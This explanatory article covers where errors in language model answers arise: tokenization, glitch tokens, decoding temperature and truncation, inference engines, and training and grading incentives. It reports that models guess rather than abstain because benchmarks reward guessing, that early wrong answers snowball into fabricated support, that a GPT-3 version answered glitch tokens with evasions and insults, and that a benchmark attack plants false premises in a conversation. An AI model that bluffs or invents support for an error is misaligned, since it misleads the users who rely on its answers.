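# How tokenizers, decoding settings and inference engines contribute to errors in language model output

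## What happens between a prompt and an answer, and where can an error enter?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are true, so a false date or an invented court case is stated as confidently as a real one. Many people call these errors hallucinations, and the usual explanations focus on the trained network, the large mathematical function at the centre of the system, whose billions of numerical settings (its weights) come from training on text.

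A tokenizer turns the prompt into numbers before that network runs, an inference engine does the network's arithmetic, and a decoding rule then chooses among its candidate tokens. Any of the three can change the answer, so some errors start outside the network. Changing the settings or software may fix these errors even for someone who can't retrain the model.

The prompt "The capital of Australia is" is short enough to trace from input to answer. The correct continuation is Canberra, but Sydney is a natural mistake because it is bigger and better known abroad.

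### From text to scores

The network computes with numbers, so the tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single bytes. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), a mathematical account of how such models generate text, puts vocabulary size on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Common words tend to have their own entries, while rarer words are split into several tokens. The example would probably become five tokens, one for each word, though another model's tokenizer might split it differently. The network receives only the five numbers, not the letters.

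A chatbot also adds tokens to the prompt that the user never sees. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role such as developer, user, assistant or tool. The network takes a single sequence of tokens, so software has to write the roles into that sequence using a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking and where each message starts and ends. The template would put a marker before the example to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Many programs fill in the template first and then run the tokenizer on the result. Training has made an answer likely to follow those markers. Without them, the most likely continuation may be the rest of some document in which the sentence could have appeared.

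Researchers who compare inference engines treat the template as a possible source of error. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, applied each tokenizer's own template outside the engines so that no engine could substitute a different one. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) tested Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, with Ollama's own tokenizer and copy of the model. The paper acknowledges that it therefore cannot attribute Ollama's differences in score to any single cause.

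Wording and layout change the token sequence too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had models label business texts and found that choices such as the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Because that range includes changes of model as well as phrasing, it doesn't measure the effect of phrasing alone. They explain that a small change in the text shifts the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two labels when they are nearly tied.

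Next the network runs once over the whole sequence, a step called a forward pass. It condenses the sequence into one list of a few thousand numbers and compares that list with a similar list for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the raw score of one candidate for the next position. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for Canberra, 2.0 for Sydney and 0.0 for Melbourne, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary.

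### From scores to a word

A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.71 for Canberra, 0.26 for Sydney and 0.04 for Melbourne, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

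The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Canberra's probability is exp((3.0 − 2.0) / T) times Sydney's, so a temperature below 1 widens the lead and a temperature above 1 narrows it, but no temperature reverses the order. This suggests a limit on how much a lower temperature can improve accuracy, since it would make a false answer more likely if that answer had the highest logit.

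At this position, the network outputs a probability for every token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here Canberra. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software treats it as greedy decoding. The alternative is to draw a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. With the invented numbers, the dart lands on Sydney about one time in four.

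One reason to sample tokens at random is that greedy decoding tends to produce flat text that falls into loops. Aboulalaâ also argues that if a continuation is right in 45% of such contexts, writing it 45% of the time represents the language correctly. This is a good argument where several continuations are acceptable, as at the start of a story, but it doesn't apply to naming a capital city, where only one candidate is right and drawing any other is a mistake.

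Drawing from the full vocabulary also risks picking an unsuitable token, because thousands of them each keep a small probability and together these add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that they make up 3% of the total at each step; over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is then less than one in a million. Most systems therefore truncate, which means they discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to total 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. In the example, top-k with k = 2 removes Melbourne and leaves Canberra at 0.73 and Sydney at 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same result, because Canberra alone falls short of 0.9 but Canberra and Sydney together exceed it. With p = 0.7, only Canberra would remain. Top-k always keeps the same number of candidates,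 whereas top-p keeps fewer when one token dominates and more when many have similar probabilities.

### The loop, and the way back to text

These steps produce one token. The software appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again to score the next position. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, which have to run in order because each set of logits depends on the token chosen just before.

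The loop allows a small event at one position to affect the rest of the answer. Once the model has produced "Sydney", that word is part of the input, just like the user's text, and the likely continuations are those that follow "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The model might add a remark about the parliament that supposedly sits there, or it might correct itself ("Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra"). A bad token therefore doesn't always ruin an answer, but it changes the probabilities for everything that comes later. Pape and colleagues make the same point about inference engines, noting that a single different token early on can lead to an entirely different output.

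Generation stops when the chosen token is a special one that ends the turn, or when the software reaches a limit. On Amazon's Bedrock service, developers can also supply custom strings that halt Claude's output wherever they appear, according to AWS's *Request and Response* documentation. During generation, the tokenizer works in reverse, looking up the text for each number and joining the pieces.

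### What the inference engine adds

An inference engine is software that loads a trained model and runs it to produce text. Well-known engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. A simple program could follow the steps above, but slowly and for one user at a time. Engines are faster largely because they use three techniques, each of which is discussed later as a possible source of error.

The first is caching. At every position, the network relates the new token to all earlier ones, an operation called attention. The intermediate results for earlier tokens stay the same from round to round, so engines store them. This cache grows with the length of the text and the size of the network, and it can reach tens of gigabytes across many requests, according to *LLMRunner* (2026), which presents a tool for testing serving systems.

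Batching means computing several users' requests together. *Apt-Serve* (2025), which proposes a way to schedule these requests, describes how current systems can add new requests to the running batch and remove finished ones at each step. The other prompts in a given prompt's batch can therefore change from one token to the next. The calculations run through kernels, small programs that specialists have tuned for particular graphics chips.

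Engineers don't intend any of this to change the answer. But computers round as they add, so the order in which they add the same numbers can affect the total. A different batch size or kernel may change that order and produce a slightly different logit.

### Fabrication, corruption and divergence

A fabrication is a specific, fluent statement that is false or not supported by the sources given, such as a citation, with parties and year, of a court case that never took place. Fabrications typically begin in the trained model, which can give a false statement high probability because it is plausible as text.

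Corruption is output that a setting or a fault has shifted away from what is likely under the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 5, for example, the softmax produces such a flat distribution that a sentence about Australia may turn into code fragments and unrelated words.

Divergence is a difference between two runs of the same model on the same prompt, whether or not either run is wrong. "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" diverge, but both are right. Similarly, when Pape and colleagues count disagreements between engines, they include an answer that differs from the reference engine's even if it is the correct one of the two.

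A user who asks for the capital of Australia might read "Sydney" for several reasons. The trained network may have scored Sydney 3.0 and Canberra 2.0, the reverse of the invented scores, because Sydney appears so often near the word "Australia" in its training text. Greedy decoding then writes "Sydney" every time, even though all the software around the network works correctly. Or the network may have scored Canberra highest, but a bug in the truncation step removed it and left Sydney as the best remaining candidate, which makes the output corrupt. Or the runs may have diverged because the two logits were almost equal, say 2.5001 and 2.5000, and rounding put Canberra ahead yesterday and Sydney, the wrong answer, ahead today.

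The labels can overlap. "Sydney" is just as false and fluent in the second and third cases as in the first, so it fits the definition of a fabrication in all of them, but the cases differ in where a repair would have to be made. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 with the original numbers is harder to classify. It produces "Sydney" about a quarter of the time even when the software works correctly, because training gave Sydney a probability of 0.26. That probability is the source of the error. Sampling made the error visible in the text, and greedy decoding would have hidden it without removing it.

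### Who controls which stage

The answer depends on whether the developer has published the weights.

| Stage | Open-weight model on one's own machine | Closed model through a company's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and chat template | The developer publishes them; the user's engine may apply its own version | The developer and the serving company; the user supplies only the messages |
| Weights, and so the logits | The developer, though the user may retrain them or store them with fewer bits | The developer |
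| Temperature and truncation | The user, or the engine's defaults where the user sets nothing | The serving company, and the user where the interface accepts settings |
| Inference engine | The user | The serving company |

Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. Of these, 121 were programs for users to run themselves, 51 were managed platforms, all proprietary, and 28 were aggregators or routers, which connect users to other providers. When someone uses an open-weight model through a managed platform, the weights come from the developer, but the platform's operator chooses much of the rest of the setup.

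With closed models, control over temperature and truncation has been moving from users to companies. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p in its programming interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce tool errors, according to its *Release Notes*. Developers could still change it back. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out in 2026, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and it can also return one on Claude Haiku 5.5, from October. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* instead points developers to an "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

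OpenAI has made a similar change, though the evidence comes partly from users. According to an error message one user posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gpt-5-nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.2, which accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", according to a table another user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

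These restrictions also make errors harder to diagnose. To tell the three versions of "Sydney" apart, a user has to see the token probabilities, or at least rerun the prompt under settings they have fixed. The user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest for the same OpenAI thread found that it accepted a temperature setting but did not return token probabilities. With such a model, a user can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes, but cannot see whether "Canberra" was ever more probable than "Sydney".

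## Why does a trained model give probability to false statements, and can training change that?

The scores that a decoding rule receives don't indicate whether a continuation is true or false. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the rule uses these scores to select among first words such as "Canberra", "Sydney" and the "I" of "I don't know". The network may contain other information about whether it can answer, but that information can affect the selection only if it changes the scores.

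Two stages of training produce the scores. In pretraining, the network becomes a base model by learning to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then uses example conversations, human ratings and automatic rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

### Why true training text still leads to errors

Some false statements come straight from the training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make errors even if all its training text were true. They prove that a model that does badly at recognising valid statements must also do badly at producing them.

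Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and marks it as an error otherwise. Call the share of wrong marks err_iiv, for "is it valid", and call the probability that the model's own output is an error err. Then

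err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing an error's probability under the model with its weight in the test. If the model marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error's weight in the test is only 1/(2|E|), because the errors together make up half the test. Each such mistake therefore counts at least twice as much when the model generates text. The model can also mark a valid statement as an error, which means it assigns low probability to a statement that has probability in the training text. A calibrated model gives the low-probability group about the same total probability as the training text does. Valid statements in the group can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

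The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Here δ measures only a weaker form of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it aims to reduce prediction error. If the model gave those statements too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce that error.

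### The case of birthdays

A network can learn spelling because it has patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from the rest of the text. If the training data never mentioned the birthday, all 365 dates are equally plausible, and any date the model gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 0.2. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would concern people missing from the training text, and a calibrated base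 model that answers them will nearly always be wrong.

The facts seen only once in training serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from it, and the model may have memorised all of these once-seen facts. The paper also proves that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate.

The exact bound subtracts some corrections. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

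where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, here 364. For 100 million examples and δ = 0, this comes to 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or a minimum error rate of 18%. With one million examples the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. So the paper's rule of thumb, that 20% once-seen facts mean at least 20% errors, holds only for very large samples.

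Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it and are small enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 statements listing a film's actors, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts recurred. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false outputs rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half of what the rule of thumb gives, but it is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. The exact coefficients changed with the type and size of model, so the results support the direction of the effect more than its magnitude.

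Their other experiment used the calibration term. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about facts it had learned well, and this cut false outputs by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound, reviewed the paper.

### What the bound leaves open

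The bound does not explain the "Sydney" error. Training text repeats national capitals so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, acknowledges that publications should also have a low singleton rate, because web pages, CVs and other papers mention them. Yet models have been notorious for making them up. The paper's explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but it means that the birthday argument does not cover one of the best-known kinds of fabrication.

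The bound also depends on its assumptions, which in the birthday version are that each correct answer is random, independent of the others and expressible in only one way. Kalai and Vempala's original bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), relied on different assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of facts it leaves out, unless one also assumes that probabilities are spread regularly across facts. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because its correction for sample size shrinks as N grows, but it does so by assuming that the facts have no pattern.

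The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But it would imitate its training text poorly, so δ would be large. This is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up a birthday through search also has information that was not among the N training examples, so the birthday bound no longer limits it if the search finds the date.

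The decoding rule also matters, because err describes text sampled from the model's own probabilities, as happens at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding produces a different and usually uncalibrated distribution, so the guarantee may not apply to it. Even so, greedy decoding is little help with a birthday the model never learned, because always answering 1 January is wrong as often as picking a date at random.

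### How later training sharpens the probabilities

Post-training can move a model away from calibration in a useful way, by teaching it to abstain, but in practice it can also make wrong answers more confident. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is an early example. OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that the base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, made it less so.

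Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied the effect in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They compared base models with versions given instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. At the first token of a short answer, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a correct answer. That total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the tuned models' wrong answers, and the share grew with model size.

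Greedy decoding can produce a wrong answer even when the correct one is more probable overall, because it compares single tokens and the correct answer's probability may be split among several ways of writing it. In one of their examples, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, and all the correct openings together had 0.501. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a different answer, because its probability of 0.312 was higher than that of any single correct opening.

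The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the model had the right answer available. In about 80% of these cases, greedy decoding chose a token that could begin the correct answer but went wrong later, for instance by producing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high score for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model gave "Adam Smith" a high probability. Cases like the cathedral, where the first token was wrong, made up only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' wrong answers. Yeom and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it matched none of the listed names, so some of the errors may have been correct answers worded differently.

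The comparison with base models is better evidence about training. When the first token was wrong, base models of every size gave it a probability of about 0.30. In the tuned models, that probability rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. Instruction tuning seems to concentrate probability on the most likely token whether or not it is right, much as a lower temperature would. A user who samples several answers from a tuned model would see the same error more consistently and could mistake the consistency for knowledge.

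### When an early error shapes the rest of the answer

The wrong token can then lead to more errors through the loop described earlier. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations can "snowball" when a model gives a wrong answer and then produces further false statements to support it. For example, a model that wrongly answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime may go on to give a false pair of factors. If it had started with the calculation, it might have reached the right answer.

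The newer evidence is suggestive but indirect. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights and aligned them at the step where each one named its answer. At that step, the openings of the correct answer had an average probability of 0.92 in the right responses and 0.77 in the wrong ones. Within a few steps, this measure no longer helped to tell right responses from wrong ones. The probability of the tokens the model actually produced hardly changed around the step where it named its answer, so the model's apparent confidence gave little sign of an error.

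Other studies have followed errors from one message to the next. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), an attacker inserts a false premise about an image into the third turn of a conversation, then asks for explanations based on it. The models tended to stay consistent with the false history and neglect the image. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false figures through a chain of four AI agents, each working from the previous one's output. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, became 21.1 percentage points worse at detecting the errors over the four stages, and 23.7% of the errors escaped detection. Checking at each handover cut surviving errors by 42.2 percentage points compared with checking only at the end with the same tools. This is good evidence for checking early in a chain, but both experiments studied errors carried over from finished messages, which differ from an error in a single token halfway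 through a sentence.

Letting a model reason before it answers made almost no difference in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a constructed reference world. If early commitment caused most errors, reasoning should have reduced them. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes. These results count against the idea that more reasoning is a general remedy, but the benchmark wasn't designed to isolate snowballing, and most of its other categories had error rates too low to leave much room for improvement.

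### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever its answer would probably be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores better on average even when p is as small as 1/365, the chance of getting a birthday right at random.

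If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). When a model is 30% likely to be right, guessing averages 0.3 points without a penalty and −0.4 points with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, the average is above zero only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

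"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares o4-mini, which almost always answers, with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often declines. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper and got somewhat different figures. The last column gives the score with a penalty of 1, in points per 100 questions.

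| Test and model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| Rerun, GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| Rerun, o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead in both tests, although it makes about three times as many errors.

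In the rerun, when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Compared with its usual behaviour, it gave about 6 more correct answers and about 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. When it declined to answer as usual, the model therefore gave up roughly one correct answer for every ten errors it avoided. Most people looking up a fact would probably accept that trade, but SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and on easier questions the model could lose more correct answers for each error it avoids.

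Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also changed the behaviour of larger models. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four models with a penalty of 1 for each error. Telling the models how errors and abstentions would count raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. These gains required no retraining, so some of the guessing must depend on what the prompt asks for. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

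These experiments show that accuracy scores favour models that guess. They don't show that the scores made the models guess. Testing that would require training similar models under different grading rules. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The paper argues that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark results. This is credible, especially since three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI, but it is an argument about incentives rather than experimental evidence.

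### What training for abstention can achieve

Developers can train models to abstain in several ways. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) mentions special tokens that express uncertainty and datasets that train models to refuse unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning can also penalise wrong answers more than refusals. The error rate was 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which suggests that a large reduction is possible. But the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so we can't tell from this comparison how much any one training method contributed.

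Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how much room for improvement exists inside the network. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion weights a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced its first token, they took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. With greedy decoding, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

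When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The scores therefore contain some information about whether a question can be answered. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered them. This share ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

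To find out where the warning gets lost, the researchers measured which of the network's components affected the margin. Typically, about 5% of them accounted for the decision. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the later components, even a thousandfold, barely changed the number of unsupported answers.

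A small additional network did help. It uses the activity of these components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did, and it cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5. More cautious models usually refuse more questions they could have answered, so improving both measures suggests that the models were making poor use of information they already had. The gains carried over to benchmarks not used to train the small network and to models of 27 to 35 billion weights. The network needs access to the model's internal activity, so people who run open-weight models could add one themselves, but users of a closed model would have to wait for the developer to do it.

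## Which errors come from the tokenizer?

A tokenizer determines which token numbers the network receives, and the network can use only what it learned about those tokens in training. It learns almost nothing about some tokens, and for most others it learns what the token means but only indirectly which letters it contains. The tokenizer stores no facts, so it can't by itself cause factual errors such as a wrong birthday or capital city.

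### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) describes as the de facto standard. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single bytes and a sample of text. It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is large enough.

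Suppose the sample contains "car" four times, "cart" three times and "art" twice. The pair a-r occurs nine times, more than c-a (seven) or r-t (five), so "ar" becomes the first new token. Now c-ar occurs seven times and ar-t five times, so the next merge creates "car". After that, car-t occurs three times and ar-t only twice, so the third merge creates "cart". To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "cart" becomes one token, while "art" becomes "ar" and "t".

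Merging never removes the older tokens. If the network then trains on text that mentions cars and carts but never art, "ar" stays in the vocabulary but never occurs in training. Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers also tend to build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller sample of text that may differ from the network's training text. A string can be common in the tokenizer's sample and almost absent from the network's. For example, the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, includes long runs of placeholder Latin from a single document about the length of Java variable names.

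### Glitch tokens

A network stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token and looks it up when the token appears in the input. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered GPT embeddings and kept finding the same strange strings nearest the cluster centres. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that includes the leading space. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 responded with evasions and insults, including "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

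They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with similar prompts and narrowed them down to 374 that caused trouble. About 241 were fragments of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so behaved more like " SolidGoldMagikarp". By 14 February 2023, nine days after the post appeared, ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, though OpenAI's older models still did.

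Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Its most active members posted so often that their usernames probably became tokens, and a later filter probably removed their comments from the network's training text because they contained only numbers. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the data. The answer "182" fits this explanation, but it also suggests that some of those comments got through the filter, because otherwise the network could not have linked the name with numbers.

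Land and Bartolo explain why such tokens fail as both input and output. When a token never appears in the training input, its embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, at least in models with separate input and output embeddings. The token is also never the correct next token, so training keeps pushing its logit down. As a result, a prompt containing the token gives the model almost no information about it, and the model can hardly produce it in reply.

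Researchers looked for glitch tokens without trying every string by hand. Their program picked the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. On OLMo, a model with public training data, they also ran the prompts on the whole vocabulary of 49,575 tokens. By this measure, 191 tokens were under-trained, and 175 of those were in the 2% the program had picked.

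Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Differences between models support the explanation that these tokens result from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which reuses the GPT-2 tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the same dataset as the model, had 10. Many of the identified tokens also caused errors in closed models, and OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o responded to them with hallucinations or endless repetition.

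### Repairing glitch tokens from outside

One solution is to give the network the same text in other tokens, since it may know the text even though it has learned little about the original token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GlitchPatch* on ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. In their opening example, a model received "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a single token and described a fort-building game. When the text had a space between "fort" and "awesome", it described the icon library.

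Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token can also break normal tokens. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". On Qwen3.8-27B, deleting these rules repaired 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of tokens that failed rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

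GlitchPatch keeps the merge rules and swaps the tokens afterwards. Before the model goes into service, a program finds different ways to cover a glitch token's text with normal tokens and ranks them with a cheap estimate. It then tests up to eight candidates with prompts that ask the model to repeat the string, spell it or count its characters. A candidate has to pass three check prompts. Twelve other prompts determine its score:

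U = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8

P is the number of these prompts that the model passed with the original token, R is how many of those it fails with the candidate, F is how many failures the candidate repairs, and A is how many tokens the candidate adds. If the model originally passed five prompts, and a candidate repairs six, breaks one and adds two tokens, U is 0.500 − 0.400 − 0.005 = 0.095, so breaking one prompt cancels most of the benefit of repairing six. The program picks the highest-scoring candidate if its score is above 0.05, and saves it if it passes four further prompts. When the model is in use, the software only has to look up each token in the saved table and replace it if it has an entry.

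GlitchPatch repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.50% for the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.04% for Llama 3.1 70B. The best earlier method, which trains an addition to the network, repaired 70.73%. GlitchPatch caused no new failures among normal tokens, as expected, because its table never replaces them.

These percentages depend on a broad definition of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model can't repeat it, can't spell it or can't count its characters, which covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. GlitchPatch also works under a narrower definition that includes only tokens the model can't repeat. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, about 7%, and GlitchPatch repaired 84.95% of those.

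Each table works for only one model, and building it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight data-centre graphics chips. Users of a closed model depend on the provider to build the table, though they can try adding a space or hyphen to a troublesome name. Tang and colleagues cite online posts about glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but strange output from a closed model is weak evidence of a glitch token because other faults could also produce it.

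### Letters and digits

A language model asked to count the r's in "strawberry" may receive the word as two tokens, "straw" and "berry", so it has to rely on what it learned about spelling from training text that spells words out.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the tokenizer's effect by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with one character per token, without retraining it. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The tokenizer therefore caused some of the errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the letter-counting answers wrong when it received every letter separately. The tokenizer's share of the errors could be larger than these results suggest, because the model had never trained on text in that form.

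The effect on arithmetic was larger still. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. What "849" is worth then depends on how many digits follow it. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which matches the way people write thousands. To add 4877278482, or 4, 877, 278 and 482, one can work through the groups from the right:

- 913 + 482 = 1395, so write 395 and carry 1
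- 079 + 278 + 1 = 358
- 492 + 877 = 1369, so write 369 and carry 1
- 8 + 4 + 1 = 13

Grouping digits from the right, as the commas do in 13,369,358,395, raised the model's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The weights and questions were the same, so the grouping accounts for the whole difference. Users may get a similar benefit by writing large numbers with commas, though Zheng and colleagues did not test that.

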